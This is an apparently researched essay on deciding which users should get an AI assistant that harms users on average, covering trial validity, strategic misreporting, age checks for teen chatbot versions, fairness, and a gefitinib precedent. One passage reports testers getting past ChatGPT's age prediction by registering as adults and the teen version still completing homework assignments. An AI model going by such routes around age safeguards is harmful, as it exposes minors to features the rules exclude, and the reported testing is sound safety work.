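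Updates can also arrive during a trial. According to Paskov and colleagues, the comparison between groups remains fair if everyone with the assistant gets the update at the same time, but the result then applies to a changing product rather than a particular model. If some participants get the update before others, the comparison may be unfair. The experts they interviewed wanted AI companies to guarantee researchers a fixed version throughout a study. An operator who owns the assistant could also keep serving the tested version to the selected users after the trial, though those users would miss any improvements.

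Whether a finding from one time holds at another is a general problem, which Munger (2019) calls temporal validity in *Knowledge Decays*. He argues that findings about fast-changing subjects can go out of date fast enough to be a large source of error. A bigger trial does little to reduce this error, because recruiting more people usually takes longer and gives the subject more time to change.

Users also change as they grow more familiar with language models. If a rule selects users by their experience with AI, a customer the operator turned away in January may qualify by July. But learning can be slow. In METR's first trial, Becker and colleagues saw no clear improvement during the programmers' first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor.

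### Prompted use, short trials and other people

Participants in a trial use the assistant partly because researchers have asked them to. Guingrich and Graziano's participants had to use Replika every day, while a customer may open it twice and stop, or talk to it all evening. Some of the programmers in METR's trial said the experiment had led them to overuse AI. Becker and colleagues checked whether this overuse explained the slowdown, and found a similar slowdown among programmers who reported normal use.

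People in a drug trial usually do not know whether they have the drug or a placebo, but people chatting with an AI assistant know they are using one. Paskov and colleagues note that a trial's result may therefore partly reflect what users believe AI can do, and those beliefs may change after the trial. The trial also compares users with participants who agreed to do without the assistant, whereas a customer whom the operator turns away can open a competitor's product.

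Most trials are also too short to measure the outcome that matters most, so researchers rely on an early stand-in. Pearl and Bareinboim give the example of cholesterol as a stand-in for heart disease. Once a trial has shown that cholesterol predicts heart disease, drug makers look for ways to lower cholesterol directly, and that link may no longer hold. An operator might find that pupils who finish more homework with a tutor also do better in the exam months later. If the product team then redesigns the tutor to increase homework completion, for example by giving bigger hints, finished homework may stop predicting exam results, and a rule that selects pupils by their homework gains would then pick the wrong ones.

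Finally, an assistant can affect people who do not use it. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied records of 300 million work events at 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. AI agents made programmers more productive at writing code, but colleagues took longer to review it, asked for revisions more often and left more comments, so only part of the gain in coding reached the firms' output.

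A trial that measures each programmer's own coding time would count the time an AI assistant saves but could miss the extra work for reviewers. If one programmer in twenty has the assistant, reviewers can probably keep up with the extra code, but if half the firm has it, a queue may form. The effect on each programmer would then depend on how many others the rule selects, and a trial that gives the assistant to only a few people cannot show that.

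### Withholding help changes how people use it

The formula for a rule's value counts an unserved user as unaffected. That may be wrong when the operator switches an assistant on and off case by case, because withholding advice in one case can change how the user treats advice in the next. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested this with personal finance decisions.

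Participants made eight decisions, such as choosing a credit card. For each one, they picked an option, saw the AI's advice and could then change their choice. Every decision had two good options, and the AI always recommended one of them. Half of the participants, chosen at random, were told that the AI would give advice only when it would be useful. On two of the middle four decisions, they saw the message "No advice available." The researchers picked those two at random, so the message was unrelated to the quality of the advice. The other participants got advice every time. In the last two decisions, both groups got advice on the same terms, and the researchers counted how often people switched to the recommended option.

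The effect of the AI's earlier silences depended on how highly users had rated their own financial skill at the start. Of the 455 people in the analysis, the 115 who had rated themselves highly took the AI's advice 53 per cent of the time if it had sometimes stayed silent and 38 per cent if it had always spoken. For the other 340, the figures were 68 and 73 per cent. The difference between the two effects is statistically significant (p = 0.016), though the small drop among the less confident could be chance. Averaged over all participants, the two changes almost cancel out.

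Before the AI first stayed silent, confident users in both groups were about equally likely to take its advice when their own first choice was wrong. Afterwards, acceptance fell from 57 to 41 per cent among those who got constant advice and rose slightly, from 61 to 67 per cent, among those who had seen the AI stay silent. Most of the resulting gap came from the fall under constant advice. The confident users who had seen the AI stay silent also reported less mental effort, which may be why they kept taking its advice. How people responded to silence depended on how skilled they believed they were, and was not predicted by their actual accuracy.

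There are two reasons for caution. First, the researchers recruited 600 people and excluded those who failed various checks, including one on whether they had understood their group's instructions. The exclusions were planned but came after the random assignment and left 242 people in one group and 213 in the other, so the groups may no longer be fully comparable. Second, in cases where the other group got no advice, the people with constant advice got a suggestion to take the alternative good option, even if they had already chosen well, which might annoy a confident person. Wolczynski and colleagues looked for signs that such disagreements had caused the decline and found none.

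The same could happen with the courtroom rule that Ben-Michael and colleagues learned from randomly chosen cases. A judge who sees the risk assessment rarely, and only for people it rates as dangerous, may give it more or less weight than before. To find out, researchers would have to test the whole rule, including the cases where it withholds the assessment, because the effect of the rule is not the sum of the effects in single cases.

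### Rules that allow for a shift

An operator who expects customers to differ from participants can choose a rule that would still work if they did. Statisticians call this distributionally robust policy learning. The analyst specifies a set of populations that the operator might plausibly face, finds each rule's value in the population where it performs worst, and picks the rule for which that worst value is highest:

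choose π to maximise the minimum of V(π, Q) over all populations Q in the set

Here V(π, Q) is the value of rule π in population Q. The set usually contains every population within some chosen distance of the trial's. In the running example it can be simpler. Suppose the operator believes that between 20 and 40 per cent of customers are gainers, and that each rule's accuracy will stay the same. These are the net points per 1,000 customers:

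| Rule | 20% gainers | 30% gainers | 40% gainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve 70% of gainers and 30% of losers | −160 | +210 | +580 |
| Serve 30% of gainers and 10% of losers | 0 | +150 | +300 |
| Serve 20% of gainers and 5% of losers | +40 | +135 | +230 |
| Serve nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robust choice is the strictest rule that still serves somebody, because its worst result is +40. If customers are just like the trial participants, this rule gives up 75 points per 1,000 customers (210 − 135) and leaves 80 per cent of the gainers without help. If customers include more gainers than the trial did, it gives up 350 points.

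The choice depends heavily on how large a shift the operator allows for. Even the strictest rule does net harm once the share of gainers falls below about 16 per cent, so an operator who considers 10 per cent possible should serve nobody. When the assistant is harmful on average and the rule makes some mistakes, an operator who allows for a large enough shift will always reach that conclusion.

Instead of guarding against the worst result, a cautious operator could compare each rule with whichever rule would have been best, and choose the rule whose largest shortfall is smallest. The 70 per cent rule falls short by at most 200 points, when it loses 160 and the strictest rule would have gained 40. The strictest rule falls short by up to 350. By this standard the operator should keep the 70 per cent rule, which would be rejected when guarding against the worst result.

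The trial cannot show how large a shift to expect, but several trials in different settings can help. *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity* (Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong, 2026) covers the case where settings differ in more ways than there are trials to compare. Its main example uses experiments in six other countries to predict the effect of small loans to poor households in Bosnia, with nine terms to describe how lending conditions differ. Six countries provide at most five independent comparisons, so the data cannot separate the effects of the nine terms. Recruiting more borrowers in the same six countries would make each country's result more precise without adding a comparison.

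One of their small examples can be adapted to an assistant. Suppose that an old model with short sessions has an effect of −0.5 points on users, while a new model with long sessions has an effect of +0.7. Changing both the model and the session length adds 1.2 points, but the trials do not show how much each change contributes, so the new model with short sessions could have any effect. If the operator assumes that neither change alone moves the effect by more than 1 point in either direction, each must add between 0.2 and 1. The new model with short sessions then has an effect between −0.3 and +0.5.

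That range still includes harm. Boyarsky and colleagues recommend adding such assumptions one at a time and reporting how each narrows the range, so readers can see which one the conclusion depends on. They add that the operator also needs a view on how to act under uncertainty, because a range alone does not determine a decision. An operator who guards against the worst result would still offer no assistant, unless a third trial, of the new model with short sessions, showed that users gain.

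## Applying a rule to real people

Otis and colleagues could sort the Kenyan business owners by past performance because they had already asked each owner about revenue and profit. A company that launched the same assistant would know a new customer's phone number and her first question. It could also ask for her revenue, but she might not keep accounts or might not want to share them with a chatbot.

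### What the operator knows when a user arrives

Study participants agree to sit a pretest or fill in a loneliness questionnaire, but a customer expects the assistant to work at once. The operator could infer her traits from how she uses it, but only after giving her access, and her behaviour may partly reflect the assistant's effect. Conversations can also reveal little about a user. The Kenyan owners' questions, for example, did not indicate whether their businesses were weak or strong.

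Errors in the inputs make the people an operator serves more like the people it refuses. In Kenya the stronger half of owners gained 0.19 standard deviations and the weaker half lost 0.09. If an operator tries to serve only the stronger half but puts a share e of each half in the wrong group, the average effect among the owners it serves is

(1 − e) × 0.19 − e × 0.09 = 0.19 − 0.28e

The operator serves half of all owners, so the rule's value is half that figure, or 0.095 with no errors. The value falls to 0.067 if a fifth of owners are put in the wrong half. Once about a third are, the rule is no better than serving everybody, which is worth 0.05. If an assistant is harmful on average, the alternative is to serve nobody, and errors can push a rule below the break-even accuracy it needs to match that.

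Survey answers in a trial contain errors as well, and the trial's estimates already reflect them. The rule performs worse in use only to the extent that the operator's information is poorer than the researchers'. The best protection is to ask trial participants the same sign-up questions that customers will later see, so that the rule's estimated value accounts for vague or mistaken answers.

### When users learn how the rule works

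That protection fails if customers have a reason to lie. Trial participants gain nothing by exaggerating their experience, since a coin toss decides who gets the assistant, but a customer the operator refused can open a second account and give different answers.

In the running example, the questionnaire selects 250 of 1,000 users, who gain 650 points in total. Of the 750 it turns away, 100 would gain from the assistant and 650 would lose, for a net loss of 1,550 points. If a random 42 per cent of those 750 lied to get in, their losses would cancel the rule's entire benefit (650 ÷ 1,550). The effect depends heavily on who lies. If only the 100 who would gain did so, the total would rise by 400 points.

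Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification. They model it as a game in which the operator announces a rule and each person then decides whether changing her answers is worth the trouble. The operator tries to choose a rule that will still work after people respond to it. If every shopkeeper overstates her revenue by a fifth, the operator can raise the cut-off by a fifth and select the same shops as before. But if only some exaggerate, the higher cut-off shuts out honest owners.

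An operator can also rely on inputs that are hard to fake. A timed test, for example, will expose a beginner who pretends to be an expert. Tests offer less protection to a rule that favours weak users, because an expert can pose as a beginner by failing on purpose.

Another remedy is to make access uncertain. Suppose people who were refused would bother to lie for a guaranteed place but not for an even chance of one. If the operator serves everyone who qualifies, all 750 refused users lie, everybody gets the assistant, and the population loses 900 points. If it holds a lottery among those who qualify, nobody lies, and the 125 winners gain 325 points in total. However, the lottery turns away half of the gainers that the questionnaire correctly identified.

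Once a gainer and a loser give identical answers, none of these methods can tell them apart, and no rule based on those answers can treat them differently. The operator also needs to know how many people will lie, which an ordinary trial cannot show. To find out, researchers would have to tell participants the rule, let them answer with access at stake, and then randomise access to the assistant both among those who qualify and among those who do not.

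Some people will change the trait itself to qualify. If a rule favours experienced users, a beginner might spend six months practising. That is good if experience is why people benefit. But if experienced users benefit because of another trait they tend to have, such as a technical job, she will qualify without becoming more likely to benefit.

### Age, the easiest trait to check

Most existing rules that sort chatbot users do so by age. Age should be among the easiest traits for an operator to get right, because people know their own age, cannot change it, and have official documents that record it, whereas no official document records loneliness.

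OpenAI launched a version of its chatbot for 13- to 17-year-olds on 18 August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the company gives users this version automatically if they give an age in that range or its software estimates that they are under 18. Teenagers can still use the chatbot, but their version filters sensitive content, reminds them to take breaks, and prompts them to work through their homework instead of copying answers. OpenAI's rules for this version also bar the model from using romantic language or implying that it has feelings.

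According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the software predicts a person's age from the topics she talks about, the times of day she uses ChatGPT, how she uses her account and how long she has had it. An adult whom it misclassifies as a teenager can prove her age to an outside company with a selfie or an identity document. OpenAI admits there that the prediction "is not perfect" but gives no error rate.

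A New York law will require companies to make a similar distinction. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, and it lets the state's attorney general sue companies that break it (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The law, *S. 9051--B* (New York State Senate, 2026), lists twelve kinds of "unsafe" feature. They include suggesting that the chatbot is human, flattering the user, asking unprompted questions about her emotions, and using personal information she shared more than twelve hours earlier. From 1 January 2027, a company may offer these features to a New Yorker only after establishing by an approved method that she is an adult. The penalty can reach $25,000 per violation.

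The law covers nearly any chatbot that holds a continuing conversation, with exceptions for customer service, tools limited to research or technical help, and businesses' internal systems. A company can avoid checking ages by turning off the listed features for everyone.

Until detailed regulations are in force, the law also lets a company accept a user's word that she is a minor, but not that she is an adult. Few adults have a reason to pose as minors, because they would lose features. The same principle would work for other rules if the operator accepted any answer that led to refusal and checked only the answers that led to access.

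### How often age checks go wrong

For approved methods, the chatbot law borrows from the state's rules on social media, which take effect on 25 January 2027. Biometric Update's *New York puts accuracy minimums for age assurance into effect* lists the largest share of minors that a method may mistake for adults:

| Age of the minor | Largest permitted share passed as adults |
|---|---|
| 0–7 | 0.1% |
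| 8–13 | 1% |
| 14–15 | 2% |
| 16 | 8% |
| 17 | 15% |

These limits don't count inconclusive checks. If every method a company offers is inconclusive, the company may presume that the user is an adult unless it knows otherwise, according to *As Age Assurance Moves Into Practice, What Can Policymakers Learn*, a commentary from KGI, a policy institute at Georgetown University. Some minors could therefore pass as adults without being counted as errors.

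OpenAI's system used to make more errors than New York's limits allow. Before the teen version came out, The Decoder reported that the system mistook minors for adults in roughly 12 per cent of cases, and that about 100 million minors used ChatGPT each week. At that rate, some 12 million of them would get the adult version. If these minors were spread evenly over the ages 13 to 17, a method that just met New York's limits would mistake 5.6 per cent of them for adults.

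A later test found no sign that the system worked. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes how testers registered accounts as 19-year-olds and then used them as young teenagers would. Over seven days they entered about 1,000 prompts on subjects such as middle-school homework and starting puberty, and eventually said they were 13. ChatGPT adjusted its replies to the stated age, but none of the accounts moved to the teen version. The testers used only a few accounts for a short time, and the system relies partly on account history, so the test does not give an error rate for ordinary teenagers. It does show that the system can miss a user who states her age.

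Mistaking adults for minors gets less attention than the opposite error. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that ChatGPT has applied its restrictions for teenagers to some adults. New York measures such errors but sets no limit on them. KGI criticises this because it rewards companies for choosing methods that wrongly refuse adults. The test reports also don't have to be public.

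Even a low error rate among adults would affect many people, because most users are adults. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, of whom perhaps a tenth are minors. If the system correctly detected 88 per cent of 100 million minors and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of 900 million adults, it would place 88 million minors and 45 million adults in the teen version, so about a third of its users would be adults. The 5 per cent is only an illustration, but any rule for identifying an uncommon kind of user will have the same problem.

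Supporters of compulsory age checks reply that voluntary ones protect too few children. In Singapore, *Mandate age checks on AI chatbots to protect minors* (Koh, 2026) argues that without consistent checks, young users will move to the chatbots with the fewest restrictions. Among critics, the trade association NetChoice complains that New York's social media rules require every user to hand over information to screen out minors, and that the firms praising the rules sell age checks. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) prefers a setting on each device that lets parents mark its user as a child, so that chatbot companies need not collect any more information.

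### Does the effect change at eighteen?

An age limit resembles a targeting rule with age as the effect modifier. If that is the reason for the limit, one would want evidence that chatbots harm minors and harm adults less or not at all.

The official reasons are different. Hochul referred to "too many tragic incidents that should have been stopped" (Gioino, 2026, *'As New York’s mom Governor, I’m taking action'*). OpenAI appeals to developmental science and expert advice. It also mentions promising early results for students who used its study tools, but does not compare them by age. Global News cites a finding by Common Sense Media, the children's media charity behind the Youth AI Safety Institute, that 13- and 14-year-olds were more likely than older teenagers to trust a chatbot's advice. This is a good reason to suspect a larger effect on younger users, though trusting a chatbot's advice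 is not in itself a harm.

The trials of AI assistance do not show whether it harms young people more than adults, because Bastani and colleagues studied only high-school students and Kirk and colleagues studied only adults. Shen and Tamkin found that AI assistance harmed learning in programmers too, so at least that harm is not confined to the young. This evidence could justify offering the homework safeguards to adults as well.

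However, age limits may be justified even if chatbots have the same average effect on children and adults. The incidents that Hochul had in mind are rare and severe, so most trials would miss them at any age. A legislator may also believe that adults should be free to choose risks from which society should protect children.

The exact boundary is harder to defend as a prediction of harm, because a person's response to a chatbot is unlikely to change on her eighteenth birthday. New York's regulators seem to accept this, since they tolerate 15 times as many errors for 17-year-olds as for 13-year-olds. The Youth AI Safety Institute, by contrast, found no meaningful difference between the versions of ChatGPT offered to 13- and 17-year-olds.

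OpenAI could easily measure part of the effect. Accounts leave the teen version when a verified date of birth shows that the user has turned 18, so researchers could compare users a few weeks on either side of that birthday. The two groups should be almost identical apart from the version they use. The comparison would show how the safeguards affect people of about 18, though a 13-year-old might respond quite differently. For younger users, OpenAI could randomise individual safeguards whose benefit is uncertain, such as the timing of break reminders.

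### Turning away the people who have least

In Kenya a rule based on past performance would give the assistant to owners who were already doing well and refuse it to those who were struggling. Someone who objects that this is unfair is relying on three premises:

- The rule refuses mainly people who are already at a disadvantage.
- Those people would be better off with the assistant.
- An operator that can help disadvantaged people should not help only the others.

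The first premise will often be true, because test scores, income and experience with technology all tend to reflect a person's advantages. The best predictor may be a trait such as sex or disability, which the law often restricts businesses from using. Leaving that trait out does not guarantee equal access, since other questionnaire answers may be correlated with it. If the assistant helps men and harms women, a rule that ignores sex will also expose some women to harm.

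The second premise is the weak point. An assistant that lowers the revenue of struggling shops does not help their owners. When the average effect is harmful and the selected users gain, the remaining users must lose more on average than the population as a whole.

But 100 of the 750 people refused in the running example would have gained 4 points each. If they are mostly poor or inexperienced, the rule's errors mostly affect people who are least able to bear them. An operator can reduce this unfairness by asking better questions of the people it is about to refuse, but no rule can remove it while people who would gain give the same answers as people who would lose.

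The reply also needs evidence that the system would harm the people it refuses. When a treatment helps on average, withholding it from a group only because studies haven't shown a benefit for that group may deprive them of something valuable, as it did women when American regulators approved aspirin after a mini-stroke only for men. When the average effect is harmful, the presumption is that such a group would be harmed too, so refusal is easier to defend.

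Even a rule that harms nobody can widen inequality. Giving the Kenyan assistant to everyone would widen the gap between stronger and weaker firms by 0.28 standard deviations. Serving only the stronger firms would widen it by 0.19, and serving nobody would leave it unchanged. An egalitarian might prefer serving nobody, but that would leave the stronger owners poorer without making the weaker ones richer. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. The objection loses its force if the firms compete, because a stronger shop that improves with the assistant may take customers from a weaker one that was refused it, leaving the weaker owner worse off than if nobody had the assistant.

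The operator's choices also affect who gains. If it designed and tested the assistant with successful businesses in mind, the harm to struggling ones results partly from that choice. The operator may then owe them a version that works for them, whether or not it should withhold the first version from them in the meantime.

### A changed version for some, or for everyone

A changed version can make the operator's errors less costly. Suppose that in the running example a safer version gives the 300 gainers 2 points instead of 4 and has no effect on the other 700. The operator uses a rule that is right about 70 per cent of each kind of user, gives the original version to those it selects and gives the safer version to the rest. The total gain is

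(210 × 4) − (210 × 3) + (90 × 2) = 390 points

That is more than the 210 points from refusing the rest. But giving everyone the safer version would add 300 × 2, or 600 points, without sorting anyone. Sorting users would do better only if the rule were right more than about 78 per cent of the time.

Several proposals for protecting children take this approach. The privacy group EPIC (2025) suggested that social media companies switch off risky features for everyone and check a user's age only when she asks to turn them on. Zhang Renwen, a professor at Nanyang Technological University whom Koh interviewed, would turn on chatbots' youth filters by default for all users. According to ZwillGen's *New York’s Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark* (2026), New York's social media rules let companies restrict personalised feeds for minors but not shut minors out.

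A changed version is a new treatment, though, and its designers may be wrong about its effect. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, Torney and Radesky welcome separate versions for minors in principle but ask for evidence that they work. The Youth AI Safety Institute ran the same prompts on teenagers' accounts before and after the launch. After the launch, with the study mode off, a reminder about it appeared in 91 per cent of homework requests, but ChatGPT completed all 80 assignments, compared with about 80 per cent before the launch. When the study mode was on, a pupil could often press a button labelled "Show me the answer".

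Results on mental health were mixed. On 201 prompts for which psychiatrists thought ChatGPT should direct the user to help, the share of replies that named a crisis hotline fell from 33 to 23 per cent, while the share that encouraged the user to talk to a trusted adult rose from 87 to 94 per cent. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds of tests, so the teen version may not have caused these changes. The tests measured ChatGPT's replies, not what happened to any teenager.

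Usage limits help only if harm grows with use. Liu and colleagues found harm within 15 minutes, so a limit of an hour a day would not have prevented it. Among people who use AI for companionship, loneliness may cause heavy use rather than result from it. Limits can also fail to detect heavy use. In nearly 2,000 prompts on the teen version, the Youth AI Safety Institute saw only two break reminders, both in single chats of more than 150 messages. Testers who spread close to 400 prompts over several chats in three hours saw none.

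A warning leaves the decision to the user but requires her to know when it applies. The radiologists knew that AI could be wrong, yet they still followed it when it made large errors. An operator could give a more specific warning, such as that businesses with similar revenue tended to lose money after using the assistant. The operator would have to test whether owners would then ignore the bad advice, give up the assistant or carry on as before.

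### Letting users decide

If people could tell whether an assistant helps them, the operator could publish the trial results and let everyone choose whether to use it. Their choices would act as a targeting rule, so the same arithmetic would apply. In the running example, letting people choose does more good than harm only if gainers are at least 1.75 times as likely as losers to opt in.

How well people can judge whether an AI system helps them depends on what they can observe. A pupil notices that she finished her homework sooner, but not how much she would have learned by struggling with it. Even speed can be hard to judge. The programmers in METR's study thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down.

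People may still be better at comparing uses of AI than at judging whether it helps at all. METR's later trial is weak evidence of this, because AI seemed to save more time on tasks where programmers had forecast large savings. Someone with that kind of knowledge would choose sensibly between two helpful uses of an assistant, but could still be wrong about whether to use it at all.

Researchers can test people's judgement. They would show each participant the earlier results, ask whether she wants the assistant, and then randomly assign everyone to receive it or not, whatever the answer. They would estimate the effect separately for those who said yes and those who said no. If the people who said yes gain on average, the operator can let users choose and expect this to do good. If they lose on average, letting users choose will do harm on the outcome that the trial measured.

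An adult might reasonably choose the assistant even then. She may care more about finishing early than about her score on a later quiz, and she is entitled to make that choice herself. Children are the hard case, because the reason for limiting their access is often that they should not have to make such a choice alone. New York's social media rules allow a parent to consent on a child's behalf, but its chatbot law does not, so a parent who thinks her lonely 16-year-old would benefit from a companion with the restricted features cannot authorise it.

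## The case for serving only some users, premise by premise

An operator whose assistant does harm on average, but who wants to keep offering it to selected users, needs five things to be true:

1. Some group of users gains from the assistant, and the operator can identify that group in advance.
2. The operator's rule finds the group accurately enough to do more good than harm.
3. The gain lasts in real use.
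4. The operator can keep the assistant away from the people it refuses.
5. No better option exists, such as fixing the assistant.

Medicine's record of failed subgroup claims is a strong reason to doubt that any group of users benefits from a system that is harmful on average. But the argument for treating only some patients has succeeded at least once, for a lung cancer drug.

### How gefitinib found its patients

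Gefitinib is a pill that blocks signals from EGFR, a receptor that makes cells grow. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in 2003 based on studies in which every patient took the drug. Two years later, a randomised trial called ISEL compared it with a placebo in patients who had already had other treatment (*Clinical Efficacy and Toxicity of Anti-EGFR Therapy in Common Cancers*). Tumours responded more often to gefitinib, but patients taking it did not live significantly longer. The FDA then limited the drug to people in clinical trials and people it was already helping.

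Some patients in ISEL had seemed to do much better than the rest. Asian patients lived a median of 9.5 months on gefitinib and 5.5 on the placebo, according to *Epidermal growth factor receptor (EGFR) mutation and personalized therapy*, and those who had never smoked seemed to gain even more. This evidence looked much like the stroke subgroup results that later evidence did not support. In March 2006 researchers began IPASS, a trial in 1,217 East Asian patients with adenocarcinoma, a common type of lung cancer, who had smoked lightly or never. Half got gefitinib and half chemotherapy.

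The main outcome was the time until a patient's cancer grew or the patient died. The median was 5.7 months on gefitinib and 5.8 on chemotherapy, but patients on gefitinib were doing worse at three months, about the same at six and better at twelve. One would expect that pattern if the drug suited some patients and failed others. The researchers had planned to test tumours for mutations in the EGFR gene, and 437 patients had usable samples:

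| Patients | Tumours responding to gefitinib | Tumours responding to chemotherapy | Cancer progressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 261 with a mutation | 71.2% | 47.3% | later on gefitinib |
| 176 without one | 1.1% | 23.5% | sooner on gefitinib |

In IPASS, patients with a mutation progressed on gefitinib at 0.48 times the rate on chemotherapy (0.36 to 0.64), according to *Review of EGFR TKIs in Metastatic NSCLC, Including Ongoing Trials*. *Epidermal Growth Factor Receptor Tyrosine Kinase Inhibitors for Elderly Patients* reports that the differences were significant both for patients with a mutation and for those without (p < 0.001 for each). This was therefore a sign reversal by the strict standard, which no trial of AI assistance has yet met. "Harm" here means doing worse than on chemotherapy. IPASS cannot show whether patients without a mutation would have done better with no treatment.

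The finding came from an exploratory analysis of about a third of the patients, but a mechanism supported it. Women, Asian patients, people who had never smoked and people with adenocarcinoma had responded best to drugs of this kind, and *Updates in non-small cell lung cancer* notes that EGFR mutations are relatively common in the same groups. Laboratories could also test a tumour directly, so the result didn't depend on what patients said. Researchers then ran new trials that enrolled only patients with a mutation. *Advances in molecular-based personalized non-small-cell lung cancer therapy* describes two of them. In one, with 230 patients, the median time to progression or death was 10.8 months on gefitinib and 5.4 months on chemotherapy. In the other, with 177 patients, it was 9.2 months on gefitinib and 6.3 months on chemotherapy. The FDA approved gefitinib as a first treatment for patients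 with these mutations in 2015, twelve years after it first approved the drug.

The earlier traits were only proxies for the mutation. Everyone in IPASS fitted the profile of a likely responder, yet 40 per cent of those with usable samples lacked the mutation. If doctors had chosen the treatment just by whether a patient was an Asian non-smoker with adenocarcinoma, they would have given many patients without the mutation the worse of two treatments.

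Nobody has found a trait that predicts who benefits from an AI assistant the way EGFR mutations predict who benefits from gefitinib. Past performance in the Kenyan trial is the best candidate so far, but Otis and colleagues had to replace their first explanation of why it mattered. Knowing the mechanism is not enough either, because researchers in the prostate cancer trial understood how the drug worked and still could not reliably identify who benefited. Gefitinib also started from a better position than a harmful assistant would, because its effect in unselected patients was disappointing rather than harmful.

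### What regulators ask of a subgroup

The European Medicines Agency has written rules for a situation almost exactly like the operator's, in which a trial fails overall and the company points to a subgroup that did well. Its *Guideline on the investigation of subgroups in confirmatory clinical trials* (2019) says the company should usually run at least one more trial. It allows rare exceptions, such as when repeating the trial isn't feasible, or when the trial was so large that even a subgroup contains a great deal of randomised evidence.

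Even in those cases the subgroup has to meet demanding conditions. It should be a medically meaningful group that the researchers considered when planning the trial. There should be a plausible mechanism, and the effect should meet the same statistical standards the agency would apply to a whole trial. Other trials should show the same pattern. The company must also explain why a well-planned trial failed if the drug works, and why a further trial is impossible or unnecessary.

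The Kenyan result would not meet this standard. Otis and colleagues registered the split by past performance in advance, which counts in its favour, but the EMA does not take merely listing a characteristic as a sign of particular interest in it. The gain to stronger firms narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, the direction of the difference surprised the researchers, and the result comes from a single trial.

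The EMA accepts the use of statistical methods that pull extreme subgroup estimates towards the average to interpret unexpectedly good results more cautiously, but not to dismiss signs that a subgroup does worse than average. An operator with the same policy would need less evidence to refuse a group than to serve one.

### A trial of the frozen rule

A confirmatory trial can test whether the rule identifies a group that benefits. Before enrolling anyone, the operator fixes the sign-up questions, the cut-off, the version of the assistant, the outcome and the date for measuring it. An operator who chose the group after seeing the results could simply pick one that happened to do well. *Data-driven controlled subgroup selection in clinical trials* (Müller, Bornkamp and colleagues, 2026) quotes Senn and Harrell, who compared this to writing "first past the post" on a betting slip instead of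 the name of a horse.

In the simplest design, the operator puts the sign-up questions to new users and randomises only those whom the rule selects. Take the rule that is right about 70 per cent of gainers and 70 per cent of losers. The users it selects gain 0.5 points on average, and the outcome has a standard deviation of 10. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting that gain in a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, the number of people in each arm must be

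n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 10² ÷ 0.5² ≈ 6,270

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance. The two arms together need about 12,540 people. Since the rule selects 42 per cent of users, the operator has to screen about 29,900 users to find them.

More accurate rules are far cheaper to confirm:

| Accuracy for both gainers and losers | Share selected | Average gain among those selected | People per arm | People to screen |
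|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 42% | +0.5 | 6,270 | 29,900 |
| 80% | 38% | +1.4 | 780 | 4,100 |
| 90% | 34% | +2.6 | 240 | 1,400 |
| 100% | 30% | +4.0 | 100 | 650 |

A rule that barely helps is therefore the hardest to verify. An operator with a 70 per cent rule may do better to look for more informative questions before paying for the trial. It can also make the trial smaller by measuring users' performance beforehand. If a pretest explains half the variation in the outcome, adjusting for it halves the number of people the trial needs.

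Few research teams could run the trial in the top row. Of the 16 studies Paskov and colleagues discussed with their experts, the median had 110 participants and the largest had nearly 5,000. A company with a million users could recruit the required 12,540 without much difficulty, so the operator is usually best able to test the rule.

Even 12,540 people may be too few if the operator sizes the trial using the gain estimated in the search, because the winner's curse has probably inflated that estimate. If the true gain is 0.25 points rather than 0.5, the trial's chance of detecting it falls from 80 to 29 per cent.

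The 5 per cent level may be too lenient as well. The FDA revised its draft guidance on proof of effectiveness in June 2026. *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), a summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, notes the FDA's warning that the usual threshold may be insufficient when a drug was unlikely to work. That threshold allows a 2.5 per cent chance that a useless drug will appear beneficial. If only one frozen rule in ten helps and the rest have no effect, roughly a fifth of the rules that pass their trials will be useless. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 per cent would cut that share to about a twentieth, but each trial would need about 50 per cent more people.

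The FDA now approves drugs by default on one good trial plus confirmatory evidence, according to *One and Done*, a briefing by the law firm Gibson Dunn. Arnold & Porter, another law firm, adds that this evidence must be strong enough to substitute for a second trial. For an AI assistant, such evidence might be a similar gain in another country, or a mechanism that correctly predicted which users would benefit.

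### Checking the people the rule refuses

A trial limited to selected users cannot show whether the operator is right to refuse the others. Drug trials have the same problem when they use "enrichment", which means choosing participants who are more likely to show an effect. In *Enrichment Strategies for Clinical Trials to Support Determination of Effectiveness* (2019), the FDA encourages companies to include some patients who lack the marker used for selection, unless earlier studies or strong mechanistic evidence make it clear that those patients will not respond. The FDA accepts leaving them out when the drug would expose them to unreasonable risk.

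The agency cares less about this when patients can judge the benefit for themselves. Someone taking a painkiller will notice if it does nothing and can stop, but someone taking a drug to prevent a heart attack cannot tell whether it is working, so doctors need trial evidence. Users likewise cannot detect most of the harms that worry an AI operator, such as a pupil's failure to learn something.

In the running example, the check adds only 7 per cent to the size of the trial. Under the 70 per cent rule, the operator refuses 580 of every 1,000 users, of whom 90 would gain and 490 would lose, for an average loss of 1.9 points. Detecting a loss of that size takes about 430 people per arm. If the refused users turned out to gain on average, the operator would know that the rule was excluding people it should serve.

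Randomising everyone who answered the questions would be harder to justify because it would give the assistant to about 8,700 people whom the operator expects it to harm, compared with 430 in the smaller check. The operator can reduce the harm further by planning to check refused users' results early and end their part of the trial if the loss is already clear. The FDA describes such plans for patients without a marker, on the condition that researchers write them down beforehand and adjust their statistics for the extra look.

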